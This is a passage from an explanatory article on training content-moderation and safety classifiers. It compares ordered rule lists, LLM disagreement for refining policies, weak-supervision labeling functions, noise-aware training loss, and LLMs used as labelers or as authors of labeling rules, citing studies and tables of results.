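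On HateXplain, playbooks written for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also raised Macro-F1 by 6 to 15 points on two models that were not used to write them.

Badhe and Tiwari did not test LEDGER with only the ordering removed, so it is unclear how much of its performance comes from checking exceptions first. They compared it with an unordered list of corrective rules, which fixed 89 errors on HateXplain and caused 96, but those rules also had no stated limits, and nobody had tested them against decisions that were already right. Two other comparisons suggest that order is only part of the explanation. With 240 examples, the ordered playbook fixed 56 errors and caused 50 before any repairs, and fixed 62 and caused 34 afterward. Another baseline, in which the LLM rewrote the whole playbook each round and saw examples of correct decisions, reached a Macro-F1 of 67.1 on HateXplain, close to LEDGER's 68.4.

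Because an LLM applies the rules, it may not follow their order. The model also generates its own account of which rules it applied, citing 1.13 per post on average, although in a strict ordered list one rule decides each case. Code guarantees the order. The counts of errors fixed and caused would work just as well for labeling functions, and would be more reliable because the program can record exactly which rule decided each case.

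### Using disagreement to find gaps

An ordered list settles precedence, but it can't resolve the post about the former senator, because the existing clauses, in any order, leave open whether Ruiz is still a public figure. Berlin and Swanda built their method at Cisco for cases like this one. When two LLMs read the same definition and disagree about a conversation, Berlin and Swanda treat the disagreement as a sign that the definition is incomplete. A vote would produce a label without fixing the definition, so they use the disagreement to find the sentence that needs revising.

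Each Cisco specification covers one category of harm. The harassment document counts a conversation as harassment only if it has a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behavior. It also has rulings on borderline cases, worked examples and an instruction on how cautious to be when in doubt. To test a specification, the team runs LLMs from different companies on 200 to 300 real conversations. A coding agent traces each disagreement to a section of the document and drafts an edit. A person accepts, changes or rejects the edit, and the models run again. One of the resulting rulings is that a threat quoted in a report doesn't count as harassing content, which settles the question that the toy policy leaves open between H2 and H3.

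A comparison of three human annotators with three LLMs used 392 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests to chatbots. For nonviolent crime, the annotators disagreed with each other on 301.0 prompts per 1,000, and the LLMs on 84.2. The gap was much smaller for harassment, and also for hate speech, where the rates were 23.0 for the annotators and 13.5 for the LLMs.

The large difference for nonviolent crime may come mostly from the clause on piracy. A rate of 301 per 1,000 is 118 conversations, and the study describes about 100 similar requests for pirated material, such as how to download a film for free. In its example, three of the four annotators didn't flag the request, although the document explicitly lists piracy. They failed to apply an existing rule, and a short reminder might have removed much of the difference. So disagreement among people, at least, doesn't reliably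 point to missing rules.

The second test compared a one-paragraph definition with the full specification on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. With the full specification, disagreement with Claude Opus 4.6 fell for every model and category. The largest reduction, 57-fold, was for GPT-5.4 Mini on harassing intent, from 22.9 disagreements per 1,000 conversations to 0.4. The smallest was for Gemini 3.1 on hateful content, from 2.5 to 1.7.

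### Does agreement show that a label is right?

Disagreement on WildChat probably fell partly because the models flagged fewer conversations. The harassment specification allows a flag only when all three elements are unambiguously present, and as few as 16 conversations in the sample were positive under it. Two models that each flag a random 1% of conversations would disagree on about 20 per 1,000. If each flagged a random 0.2%, they would disagree on about 4 per 1,000. A narrower definition can therefore reduce disagreement without improving the models' judgments.

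A more serious problem is an exception that is clearly written but too broad. The first version of the harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures. Measured against the human labels on HarmBench, it had an F1 of 0.47 and missed 26 cases, 17 of which asked for defamatory falsehoods about named politicians. All four annotators had called 23 of the 26 harassment. Models that followed the exclusion would have agreed with one another, so it took human labels to reveal the error. By version 1.5, F1 had risen to 0.65, but the document still missed 48% of what the annotators considered harassment.

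Berlin and Swanda could fairly answer that the annotators, who often ignored the document, aren't the standard either. So neither side's agreement settles the matter, and someone with authority over the policy has to decide whether inventing a crime and attributing it to a politician is harassment.

Models can also agree because they learned the same mistakes. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which compares models that translate software, therefore treats agreement as weak evidence of correctness and disagreement as strong evidence that something needs checking. Lu and colleagues applied the same reasoning when they built their benchmark. They had two models label each case twice and sent every case with conflicting labels to experts, but also had experts audit 300 of the unanimous cases.

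Independent evidence supports the claim that disagreement often reveals unclear rules. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three LLMs judge whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. One flagged 48% of the responses, and the other two flagged about 36%. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most to different interpretations of the rules, not to oversights.

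O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, reach a similar conclusion about human moderators at Reddit. They had an LLM check whether the written rules could justify each of a moderation model's decisions. In the 6,760 cases where the model and a human moderator disagreed, only 19.4% of the model's decisions were indefensible under the rules. In the rest, the rules supported the model's decision, and the human had either relied on an unwritten norm or chosen another defensible outcome. In about 6% of decisions, the model and the human agreed but the rules supported neither. These percentages depend on the LLM's judgments, which they compared with human ratings on just 30 cases.

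They also tested whether more detailed rules help, giving the checking model three versions of the same rules for 37,286 decisions from the forum r/AskReddit. When the model had only the headings, the rules could also have justified the opposite decision in 18.2% of cases. Adding short descriptions cut this to 8.8%, and adding the full text, with exceptions and examples, cut it to 7.4%. This supports Cisco's case for detailed definitions, although most of the benefit came from the short descriptions.

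### The case for voting

Voting is still a reasonable way to resolve the conflicts that really are noise, and there are many of them. In 93% of the disagreements between GPT-5.4 Nano and Opus under the full specifications, Nano was the one that flagged the conversation, often because it matched a harmful keyword and ignored the exclusion that followed. Berlin and Swanda accept that some disagreements reveal no gap and that some of the proposed edits mislead reviewers. They also recommend combining the specifications with "LLM consensus panels", so they object to using votes to decide what a policy means, but not to using them to produce labels.

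Labeling functions are much cruder than LLMs, so they need voting more. A rule that looks for the word "budget" will often misfire, and a policy team that treated every misfire as a question about the policy would soon have too many to answer.

The data programming experiments also provide direct evidence against ordered lists. The label model beat an ordered list of the same labeling functions, which developers had often spent weeks tuning, in every comparison across three tasks and two kinds of classifier. The gains ranged from 0.5 to 4.9 points of F1 and averaged 2.34. But the rules conflicted on at most about 2% of items, so most of the gain probably came from marking some labels as less certain, not from resolving conflicts differently. More importantly, developers ordered those lists by guessing which rules were more reliable. The experiments don't test cases where the policy itself,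 not a developer's guess, puts one clause above another.

The two methods can be combined. Several rules can vote on whether a post contains an insult, several others can vote on whether it is a report of abuse, and the policy's logic can then combine the two answers. If the post has a 0.9 probability of containing an insult and a 0.95 probability of being a report, and the two estimates are independent, the probability of a violation (an insult that is not a report) is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Estimating the rules' accuracies from agreement alone would take at least three independent rules for each clause. Few teams will have that many for their exceptions, so the rest would need some gold labels for those clauses.

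Neither voting nor ordering can label a post that the policy doesn't settle. After all of Cisco's revisions, three leading models still disagreed 191 times on WildChat. In a hand-checked sample, most of the disagreements were ambiguous, with each model citing a different provision of the same document. More than 20 involved a rule against slurs and an exclusion for educational use, and stating which one takes precedence would probably resolve them. Others depended on how suspicious to be of the user, which is harder to write down.

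Some gaps are deliberate. O'Herlihy and Català argue that Reddit's broad principles let moderators deal with situations nobody foresaw, and that very specific rules create loopholes. A team that closes every gap to make its labels consistent would lose that flexibility. If the policy's owners want to keep a gap, the safest course is to leave the affected posts out of the training data and send similar ones to human reviewers. Training on those posts with a probability of 0.14 would teach the classifier that the policy allows them.

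## Training the classifier and measuring what the rules are worth

No rule votes on the veiled threat "Lovely house. Shame if it burned down," so no method of combining votes can label it. A trained classifier still gives it a score, which is one reason to train a classifier even though the rules already produce labels.

In *Data Labeling using Weak Supervision*, 15 rules for toxic comments covered 73% of the training data, leaving more than 50,000 comments without a label. The label model was right on 74.8% of about 11,000 held-out comments, and a simple classifier trained on its output was right on 90.5%. The classifier's accuracy can't show whether it learned to recognize toxicity, because labeling every comment non-toxic would also score about 90%. Only about 10% of the comments in this kind of data are toxic, according to *Improving Classification through Weak Supervision in Context-specific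 Conversational Agent Development* (2020).

### Training on uncertain labels

Classifiers usually learn from labels that are simply "violating" or "allowed", whereas a label model produces probabilities. In *Data Programming*, Ratner and colleagues therefore adapted the loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces. If *p* is the probabilistic label and *q* is the classifier's own probability that the post is violating, the noise-aware loss for that post is

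loss = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The first term is the usual loss for a violating post, multiplied by the probability that the post is violating. The second is the usual loss for an allowed post, multiplied by the probability that it is allowed. Training minimizes the average of their sum over all posts, plus a penalty that keeps the classifier's weights small.

Suppose the label model gives a post a 0.7 probability of violating the policy. The table compares the noise-aware loss with the loss from rounding the label up to "violating".

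| Classifier's probability | Loss with a label of 0.7 | Loss with the label rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.01 |

When the label is 0.7, the loss is lowest if the classifier also outputs 0.7, and an output of 0.9 gives a higher loss than 0.5. Rounding the label to 1 would push the classifier toward more certainty than the votes support. The noise-aware loss has the same effect as training on ten copies of the post, seven labeled "violating" and three labeled "allowed".

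Uncertain posts also have less influence. Each training step moves the classifier's score in proportion to *p* − *q*. If the classifier starts at 0.5, the difference is 0.2 for a label of 0.7 and 0.5 for a certain label. A label of 0.5 moves every score toward 0.5, which is a good reason to leave out posts with no votes.

The loss is computed as if the label model's probabilities were correct. When two near-copies of a rule produce a label of 0.99 for posts whose true probability is 0.36, the classifier learns to make confident but wrong predictions about those posts.

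### Cues that no rule names

Suppose the posts caught by `threat_words` often also mention the target's home. Words about the home then help predict the label, so training gives them some weight, and the score of the veiled threat rises even though no rule checks for those words. This works only if the posts the rules miss resemble the posts they catch.

A pretrained language model finds resemblances more easily because it has already learned which words have related meanings. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained three versions of the language model RoBERTa on labels made by rules. Two had been pretrained on only 1 million and 10 million words, and the third on vastly more. The first two tended to fit the rules' labels faster than the correct labels and struggled to outperform the rules. Early in training, the third agreed better with the correct labels than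 with the rules' labels, even though it was trained only on the rules' labels. With further training, it moved toward the rules' errors.

The team therefore needs gold labels to know when to stop training. Zhu and colleagues tested five ways of training on rule-made labels across eight datasets. All five beat the rules when a gold-labeled validation set guided the choice of settings and stopping point. When the validation labels also came from the rules, the methods barely improved on the rules, and picking settings at random worked about as well as picking them with those labels.

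A classifier can sometimes be far more accurate than its rules. Jin, Wanner and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets*, sorted hateful tweets into sexist and racist ones, starting with only the two category names. The word "racist" appeared just 33 times in the 4,906 training tweets. Their system found related words in the unlabeled tweets, grouped the tweets by meaning and trained BERT on the half of each group it was most confident about. Voting with the expanded word lists classified 67% of 500 test tweets correctly, compared with 96% for the trained classifier and 98% for BERT trained on gold labels.

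Separating sexist tweets from racist ones is much easier than applying a content policy, because the two kinds of tweet are about different things and every tweet in the collection was already hateful. Applying a policy may require separating an insult from a report of that insult, which is about the same thing and uses many of the same words.

### Copying the rules' mistakes

A rule makes the same mistake on every post that fits the same pattern, and a classifier can learn that pattern as easily as a correct one. If the mistakes were random, many would cancel out over thousands of posts. But if `official_work` votes to allow every insult that appears near a senator's name and the word "budget", the classifier may learn to allow insults in posts about budgets.

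In *Rule By Example*, Clarke, Hall and colleagues (2023) generated 2,712 rules for a set of Reddit posts from phrases that annotators had highlighted as hateful. The rules caught 84% of the hateful posts, but only 11% of the posts they flagged were hateful. BERT trained on the rules' labels copied the rules almost exactly, including their flaws. It caught 87% of the hateful posts, and again only 11% of the posts it flagged were hateful.

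The errors are probably partly due to the rules only labeling posts as hateful, while any post that matched no phrase seems to have counted as harmless. Abstaining on unmatched posts and adding rules for permitted content might have prevented some of these errors.

The copied mistakes can affect some groups of people more than others. *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (2023) compares classifiers trained on Snorkel's labels with classifiers trained on gold labels. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the share of comments flagged differed between demographic groups by 56 percentage points with Snorkel's labels and by 8 points with gold labels. Including identity terms in a word list is an obvious way to create such a gap, and Clarke and colleagues warn against using them as rules. On HateXplain, though, the gap was smaller with Snorkel's labels (17 points)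 than with gold labels (24 points).

The same study corrects each labeling function before combining the votes. On CivilComments, this cut the gap to under 5 points, but F1 fell from 0.22 to 0.07 or less. Most of the improvement in fairness therefore came with a classifier that was nearly useless for finding toxic comments.

### How many gold labels would do as well?

A team needs gold labels for validation anyway, so it could train on them instead. Zhu and colleagues tested this by giving two methods the same small set of gold labels. COSINE, among the strongest methods for training on rule-made labels, used the gold labels only to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The other method ignored the rules and fine-tuned a pretrained model directly on the gold labels.

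COSINE did better than direct tuning with fewer than five gold labels per class. With ten per class, direct tuning was ahead on three of the four text-classification datasets, and it needed about 20 per class to get ahead on the fourth. A team can also train on the rules' labels first and then on the gold ones, but with 50 gold labels per class, this added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. Zhu and colleagues add that writing rules requires people who know both the subject and programming, so labeling a few dozen examples may be cheaper as well as better.

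Their datasets included news topics, film reviews and chemical relations. Ten labels per class are harder to collect when one class is rare. If 1% of posts violate a policy, a random sample of 20 posts has an 82% chance of containing no violations, and finding ten violations takes about 1,000 labels. Collecting ten labels per class for a safety classifier could therefore take a reviewer a week instead of an hour.

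### BOXWRENCH's reply

In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that such results come from benchmarks that are too easy. They reproduced Zhu and colleagues' findings on the old datasets, then built a benchmark called BOXWRENCH from tasks that have more classes, have rarer classes or need expert knowledge. For each task, they looked for the crossover point, which is the number of gold labels at which training on gold labels alone matches the better of two methods that use rules. The main method using rules trained a model on the rules' labels and then on the same gold labels, so the benchmark mostly measures what rules add to gold labels.

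The crossover came after more than 1,000 gold labels on both Banking77 (classifying customers' questions to a bank) and Amazon31 (classifying product reviews). These are the accuracies at several label counts.

| Task | Gold labels | Gold labels alone | Rules, then the same gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | about 60 | 23.6% | 56.5% |
| Banking77 | 1,000 | 84.9% | 86.5% |
| Amazon31 | about 360 | 66.0% | 68.5% |
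| Amazon31 | about 1,450 | 73.6% | 74.3% |
| Amazon31 | 5,805 | 79.0% | 79.2% |

The rules helped a lot on Banking77 when gold labels were scarce. On Amazon31 they never helped much, and the crossover came late because their small lead shrank slowly.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Banking77 has 77 classes, so 1,000 labels is only 13 per class, close to the threshold that Zhu and colleagues found. Amazon31 has 31 classes, so the same number is about 32 per class. A safety classifier that only separates violating posts from allowed ones has two classes, so Banking77 is a better guide to one that also has to name the clause a post violates.

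BOXWRENCH also shows that rule quality matters. On ChemProt, a task about chemicals and proteins, the researchers consulted a neuroscience student and revised an older set of rules. One fix stopped the keyword "not" from matching "notable". The rules' accuracy on the items they covered rose from 55% to 63%, and the crossover point doubled from about 800 gold labels to 1,600.

Another experiment used English rules to label Chinese and Japanese requests to a voice assistant. The researchers translated the requests into English, applied the rules to the translations and trained a model on the original text with the resulting labels. A model trained only on gold labels needed more than 1,000 examples to match it. A platform that applies one policy in dozens of languages might gain a lot from this method, though insults and slang probably translate less accurately than requests to play music.

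### Claude9: rules for unfair contract terms

The BOXWRENCH task most like encoding a content policy is Claude9, built from Unfair-ToS, the collection that Badhe and Tiwari also used to test LEDGER. The classifier assigns each sentence to one of eight types of potentially unfair term under EU consumer law, or to none. The standard is a written norm, as in content moderation, and violations are rare, with more than 90% of the sentences in one class.

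A law graduate student on the research team studied 24 labeled sentences, then wrote the rules using keywords, dictionaries and text patterns. If those sentences were typical, only about two were unfair, so the student must have relied mostly on legal knowledge. The method should work the same way for a content policy, with someone who understands the policy writing down what a violation looks like without waiting for thousands of examples.

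On Claude9, the model trained on gold labels alone never matched the one that also used the rules, but only 200 gold labels were available. With all 200, macro-F1 was 0.58 with the rules and 0.35 without them. The paper's text gives the gap as 5%, but its tables show more than 20 points. With 12 gold labels, the model without rules scored 0.11, the same as a program that never flags anything.

The rules barely changed accuracy, by contrast. With all 200 labels, it was 91.4% with the rules and 91.3% without them. The eight rare types of unfair term make up eight of the nine classes and so most of the macro-F1 score, while accuracy mostly reflects the ordinary sentences. To produce both results, the model with rules must have identified more of the unfair terms and wrongly flagged more of the fair ones, in roughly equal numbers. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake does more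 harm. A consumer group looking for terms to challenge would probably welcome it, but a platform that automatically deletes whatever the classifier flags might not.

Claude9 does not refute Zhu and colleagues either, because a typical set of 200 sentences would contain fewer than 20 unfair terms, or about two of each type, far short of ten per class. Reaching ten of every type would take at least 800 random labels, and more if some types are rarer than others. Claude9 shows that a few hours of an expert's time can replace several hundred gold labels when violations are rare.

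BOXWRENCH got that gain with majority vote, its default, which doesn't estimate the rules' accuracies. With 200 gold labels on Claude9, majority vote did slightly better than Dawid and Skene's method (0.57) and Snorkel's label model (0.56). The triplet method scored 0.35, no better than using no rules. So the best public evidence for encoding written norms as programs supports the programs themselves much more than the statistical methods for resolving conflicts between them.

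Contracts are also a favorable case for rules based on wording, because lawyers reuse stock phrases and don't misspell them to get past a filter, as people who post abuse often do.

### Direct evidence on hate speech and toxicity

Two of the studies already described trained classifiers for abusive content on labels produced by rules and compared them with classifiers trained on gold labels. Clarke and colleagues trained BERT on labels from either a general list of 2,957 hateful words and phrases or the phrases that annotators had highlighted. *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* used Snorkel's label model and logistic regression, a simpler classifier. The figures are F1 scores.

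| Data | Source of labels | Rules alone | Classifier trained on those labels | Classifier trained on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Word list | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Reddit posts | Word list | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Reddit posts | Annotators' phrases | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| HateXplain | Word list | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| HateXplain | Snorkel | – | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| CivilComments | Snorkel | – | 0.22 | 0.25 |

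Training on gold labels gave higher scores in every comparison, usually by a wide margin. Training a classifier improved on the word list by 8 points for the Wikipedia comments but by only about 1 point for the Reddit posts and HateXplain. The 0.73 on HateXplain is slightly below the roughly 0.75 that flagging every post would score, since more than half of the posts are hateful.

These results are stronger evidence against word lists than against labeling functions in general, because only the Snorkel rows involved a label model and none of the rules came from a policy's clauses. The gold-trained BERT classifiers learned from roughly 13,000 or more labeled posts, so the comparison shows how far the rules fall short of full hand labeling, but not how many gold labels they could replace.

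Rules can still improve a classifier when gold labels are plentiful. Clarke and colleagues' own method trains on gold labels together with an example post for each rule that applies. On the three datasets, it scored 1.3 to 2.3 F1 points higher than the same kind of language model trained on gold labels alone.

*Cheap Learning* (Castro-González, Chung and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the choice a small team faces. It compares labeling functions with small language models tuned on 16 to 1,024 gold labels for finding personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. One of the rules flags very long comments, because some abusers paste an insult repeatedly until they reach the character limit. The rules did best of all the methods when the training set had equal numbers of attacks and ordinary comments and the test set had the natural mix, but the tuned model did best when both sets had the natural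 mix. GPT-4, with no training examples, reached a macro-F1 of about 0.8, as good as almost any other method.

However, this experiment used gold labels to set the rules' weights and did not train a classifier on their output, so it tests only part of the method.

No published experiment appears to train a chatbot safety classifier from labeling functions and test it on a modern safety benchmark against gold or LLM labels. These classifiers mostly learn from human labels, LLM labels or, like *GLiGuard*, both. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes one whose training data include adversarial conversations labeled by GPT-4. The nearest work is *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024), which applies labeling functions to pairs of chatbot replies to predict which one people would prefer, not whether either breaks a rule.

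### Tuning on a few hundred labels

Training on a small set of labeled examples, the alternative to writing rules, works better now than it did in Zhu and colleagues' study because pretrained models have improved. Google's tutorial *Agile Classifiers* shows how to tune Gemma, a small open model, as a content-policy classifier by training a small number of added weights. With 200 examples from the hate-speech dataset ETHOS, a number that takes a few hours to label, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.80, and with 800 it reached 0.84.

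Some models can use past moderation decisions without any tuning. Majumdar and colleagues replaced Bluesky's written policy in the prompt with earlier decisions. On a random sample of posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.59 with the best choice of examples and 0.60 with the policy, a negligible difference given that the sample contained 27 unsafe posts. But the long prompts roughly tripled the cost and time for the leading commercial models and made open models more than six times slower, so a platform with heavy traffic would probably still prefer to train a small classifier.

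A ready-made safety classifier is a poor substitute. In the same study, Llama Guard, which Meta trained for chatbot safety, had an F1 of 0.14, while the general-purpose model it was built from had 0.44. Llama Guard still scored lower when given Bluesky's full policy.

Rare violations are also a problem when tuning on a few hundred labels, since 200 random posts would contain only about two violations if the rate is 1%. A team can use labeling functions to find posts worth labeling by hand, even if nobody trains on their votes. A sample chosen this way may contain only the kinds of violation that the rules recognize, so it should also include some posts on which every rule abstained.

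If the team does train on the rules' votes first, it should again choose posts on which the rules conflict, rather than a random sample, for the second stage's gold labels. Zhu and colleagues found that gold labels helped most when about half of them contradicted the rules' labels, and that performance dropped substantially once more than 70% agreed. Gold labels on a random sample would mostly agree with any decent set of rules.

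## Language models as labelers and as authors of rules

A team with few gold labels can use an LLM in three ways. It can ask the LLM to judge every post. It can ask narrow questions and treat each answer as one labeling function's vote. Or it can have the LLM write the labeling functions as code and run that code without the LLM.

The table compares the three for the post "He wrote 'you pathetic idiot' to me", which the harassment policy allows because it reports abuse. The costs are for 50-token posts at an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens.

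| Use of the LLM | What the team can store for this post | Cost per million posts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge every post | The prompt, the answer "allowed" and perhaps an explanation | $150 with a 100-token policy, about $5,000 with a 5,000-token one |
| Answer narrow questions | "Does the post contain an insult?" Yes: violating (H1). "Does the writer quote someone to complain about them?" Yes: allowed (H3) | $80 per question, or $4 if only 5% of posts need it |
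| Write the rules | The code and the words that triggered each vote: "idiot" near "you" (H1), "wrote" before a quotation (H3) | Under $1 in total for ten programs, plus computing time |

Asking six narrow questions about every post would cost $480, more than one direct judgment with the short policy. The questions save money when code first selects the posts that need them, as `quotes_abuse` does by checking for quotation marks. Direct judgment is expensive with a long policy. Meta's 26,298 words are roughly 35,000 tokens, so including them in every prompt would cost about $35,000 per million posts, before any discount for repeated text.

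Real costs vary even more. Huang and colleagues estimate that GPT-3.5 labels cost about $60 per million for YouTube comments and $2,100 per million for medical documents, which are much longer. GPT-4 labels for the same documents cost about $159,000 per million. These prices date from 2024 or earlier.

Cost often matters less than these figures suggest, because a team that trains its own classifier pays for labels only on the training set. Direct judgment would cost $15 for 100,000 posts with the short policy and about $500 with the long one.

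### Labels straight from the LLM

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic sets each example's label before the text is written. People write a constitution, a plain-language document that lists categories of prohibited and permitted content. An LLM then writes prompts and replies for each category, and further steps vary them, for instance through translation or rewriting as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). In deployment tests, classifiers trained on these examples raised the chatbot's refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

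This pipeline can link each example to a category in the constitution, which a bare verdict doesn't do. But the label is wrong whenever the generated text doesn't fit the requested category. If the LLM is asked for a post that quotes abuse to report it, but writes one that expresses enjoyment of the abuse, that post enters the training set labeled as allowed. The examples also reflect the LLM's version of what people post, so the team still needs real posts for testing.

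*GLiGuard* used GPT-4.1 to label the unsafe prompts and replies in an existing dataset, WildGuardTrain, with 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies. The GLiGuard model has only 0.3 billion parameters, but on prompts it averaged an F1 of 87.7, within 1.7 points of the best of the much larger models in the comparison.

GPT-4.1's labels affect the final verdict because the system marks a prompt as unsafe whenever it predicts any category of harm. The developers left out the jailbreak predictions because combining the safety and harm predictions gave the best average F1 of the decision rules they compared. The benchmarks measure only whether a text is harmful, so they provide little evidence about whether the predicted category is right. A platform that tells users which clause they violated would need to test category accuracy separately.

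The main argument for direct labeling is that LLMs can use meaning and context that patterns miss. In *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labeled items directly and was more accurate than both a smaller LLM and a set of repaired rules on six of seven datasets. On the seventh, a task about chemicals and proteins, it scored 27% and the rules 38%. The researchers suspect that the specialized terms caused the low score. Their prompt gave the possible labels without detailed definitions, but a safety team could include its policy in the prompt.

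Li and colleagues call GPT-4o's cost of $254.42 prohibitive, but few companies that run a safety classifier would agree, especially if the labels were clearly better.

### What agreement between LLMs is worth

Teams often have several LLMs label the same content and trust the labels they agree on. That agreement is less reliable the more often the models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same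 answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

That measure doesn't carry over to moderation, because with only two labels, two models that are both wrong always agree. What matters there is how often they are wrong about the same post. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for LLM judges that chose the better of two chatbot replies. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then *n* judges provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

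n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The main group of ten judges consisted of five small open models, each prompted in two styles. The correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of chatbot replies, they were equivalent to 2.9.

Suppose ten judges, each right 80% of the time, all vote "violating", and half of all posts are violating. If the judges were independent, the odds of a violation would be 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1. If the ten were equivalent to only 3.5 independent judges, the odds would be 128 to 1. This is only a rough guide, because the formula behind the 3.5 describes how much the average vote varies, not the odds for a single post. But it shows how overconfident a label model could be if it treated the votes as independent.

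Stronger models did not solve the problem. These are the results on 300 pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-model judges | 63% | 0.27 | 2.95 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Six frontier models | 68% | 0.41 | 1.96 | 67.3% |
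| Six frontier and five open models | 67% | 0.25 | 3.11 | 71.3% |

The majority vote of the three leading models was less accurate than those models were on average, so using all three had no benefit here. Adding weaker models gave the most accurate majority vote, but it beat the three-model vote by only ten pairs. On RewardBench, a more general benchmark, the three leading models scored 93.3% and the mixed group scored 91.5%, which suggests that accuracy can matter more than independence.

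Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right appears to have made the same error. Suppose that 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently errs on another 4% of items. Each judge would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46. On RewardBench, the three leading models averaged 92% accuracy with a correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among the ten weaker judges, but those judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels would have little effect on it.

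A team shouldn't treat a consensus of LLMs as gold labels. When Kim and colleagues used one LLM's answers to grade other models, models less accurate than that LLM scored too high, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. For the same reason, a classifier trained on one LLM's labels and tested against another's could look better than it is.

Correcting for shared errors can help, but not reliably. The Ising models described earlier gained several points by modeling dependence. Hossain and colleagues, however, tried two ways of discounting redundant votes on eight factuality datasets, and neither beat a plain majority vote.

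### Narrow questions as labeling functions

In *Language Models in the Loop*, Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of using prompts as labeling functions. Each function has a question and a map from answers to votes. For spam comments, one question is whether the comment asks the reader to do something. "Yes" counts as a vote for spam, and any other answer counts as an abstention. The remaining steps are the same as for rules written as code.

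The researchers translated existing hand-coded rules into questions for T0++, an open model with 11 billion parameters. They compared this with asking the model directly whether a comment was spam or whether two people were married. The scores are for classifiers trained on each set of labels.

| Task | T0++ asked directly | T0++ asked narrow questions | Original rules as code |
|---|---|---|---|
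| YouTube spam (accuracy) | 58.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| Text-message spam (F1) | 83.2 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Married couples in news (F1) | 41.5 | 62.9 | 37.9 |

Narrow questions clearly beat the direct one, but the comparison was uneven because the questions contained the original rule writers' knowledge, while the direct prompt did not define spam. A direct prompt with a written definition might have closed much of the gap. Newer models also need less guidance. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a classifier trained on GPT-3.5's direct answers reached 87% on the same YouTube task. With three smaller models from the GPT-3 family, narrow questions helped on YouTube but lowered four of the six scores on the other two tasks.

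The stronger argument for narrow questions today is that they split a decision into parts a team can check. They also handle ideas that no word list can fully cover, such as the many ways of asking someone to click a link or complaining about an insult.

An LLM can apply a question less literally than a program applies a pattern. Smith and colleagues compared a pattern that searches for "check out" with the question "Does the following comment contain the words 'check out'?" Every comment the pattern matched was spam, and it caught 45% of the spam. The question caught 58%, but only 76% of the comments it flagged were spam. The model had answered "yes" to comments that expressed a similar idea in other words, which helped to find spam even though the question was about the exact words.

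### Rules that LLMs write

*ScriptoriumWS* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, first presented at a 2023 workshop, that used OpenAI's Codex to write labeling functions for six text tasks. The generated rules applied to far more examples than the human-written ones. For spam text messages, 73 human-written rules together covered 40.5% of the messages, while eight generated rules covered all of them.

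Much of that coverage came from rules that should have abstained. One generated rule for YouTube comments works like this:

```
if comment contains "subscribe", "like", "share", "comment" or "watch"
    return SPAM
return NOT_SPAM
```

The prompt included instructions for abstaining, but the rule never abstains. It would label "I like this song" as spam and any scam containing none of its five keywords as harmless.

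With the basic prompt, the generated rules were less accurate on average than the human ones on four of the six tasks. Even some of the better figures are unimpressive. The rules generated to find married couples in news articles voted on every item and were right 81% of the time, but always answering "not married" would have been right about 93% of the time because married pairs are so rare in this task. Violations are rare in moderation too, so a team should check how often a rule's "violating" votes are right before trusting its overall accuracy.

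Alchemist, a later system from the same group, had GPT-3.5 write ten programs for each of eight tasks. Huang and colleagues compared this approach with having GPT-3.5 label every item. The results for five of the tasks follow, with F1 for the text message task and accuracy for the other four.

| Task | Cost of direct labels | Score with direct labels | Cost of ten programs | Score with programs |
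|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer documents | $15.93 | 71.6 | $0.003 | 96.8 |
| YouTube spam | $0.10 | 87.1 | $0.004 | 89.1 |
| Text-message spam | $0.24 | 90.7 | $0.004 | 90.0 |
| Film reviews | $3.40 | 73.7 | $0.004 | 66.2 |
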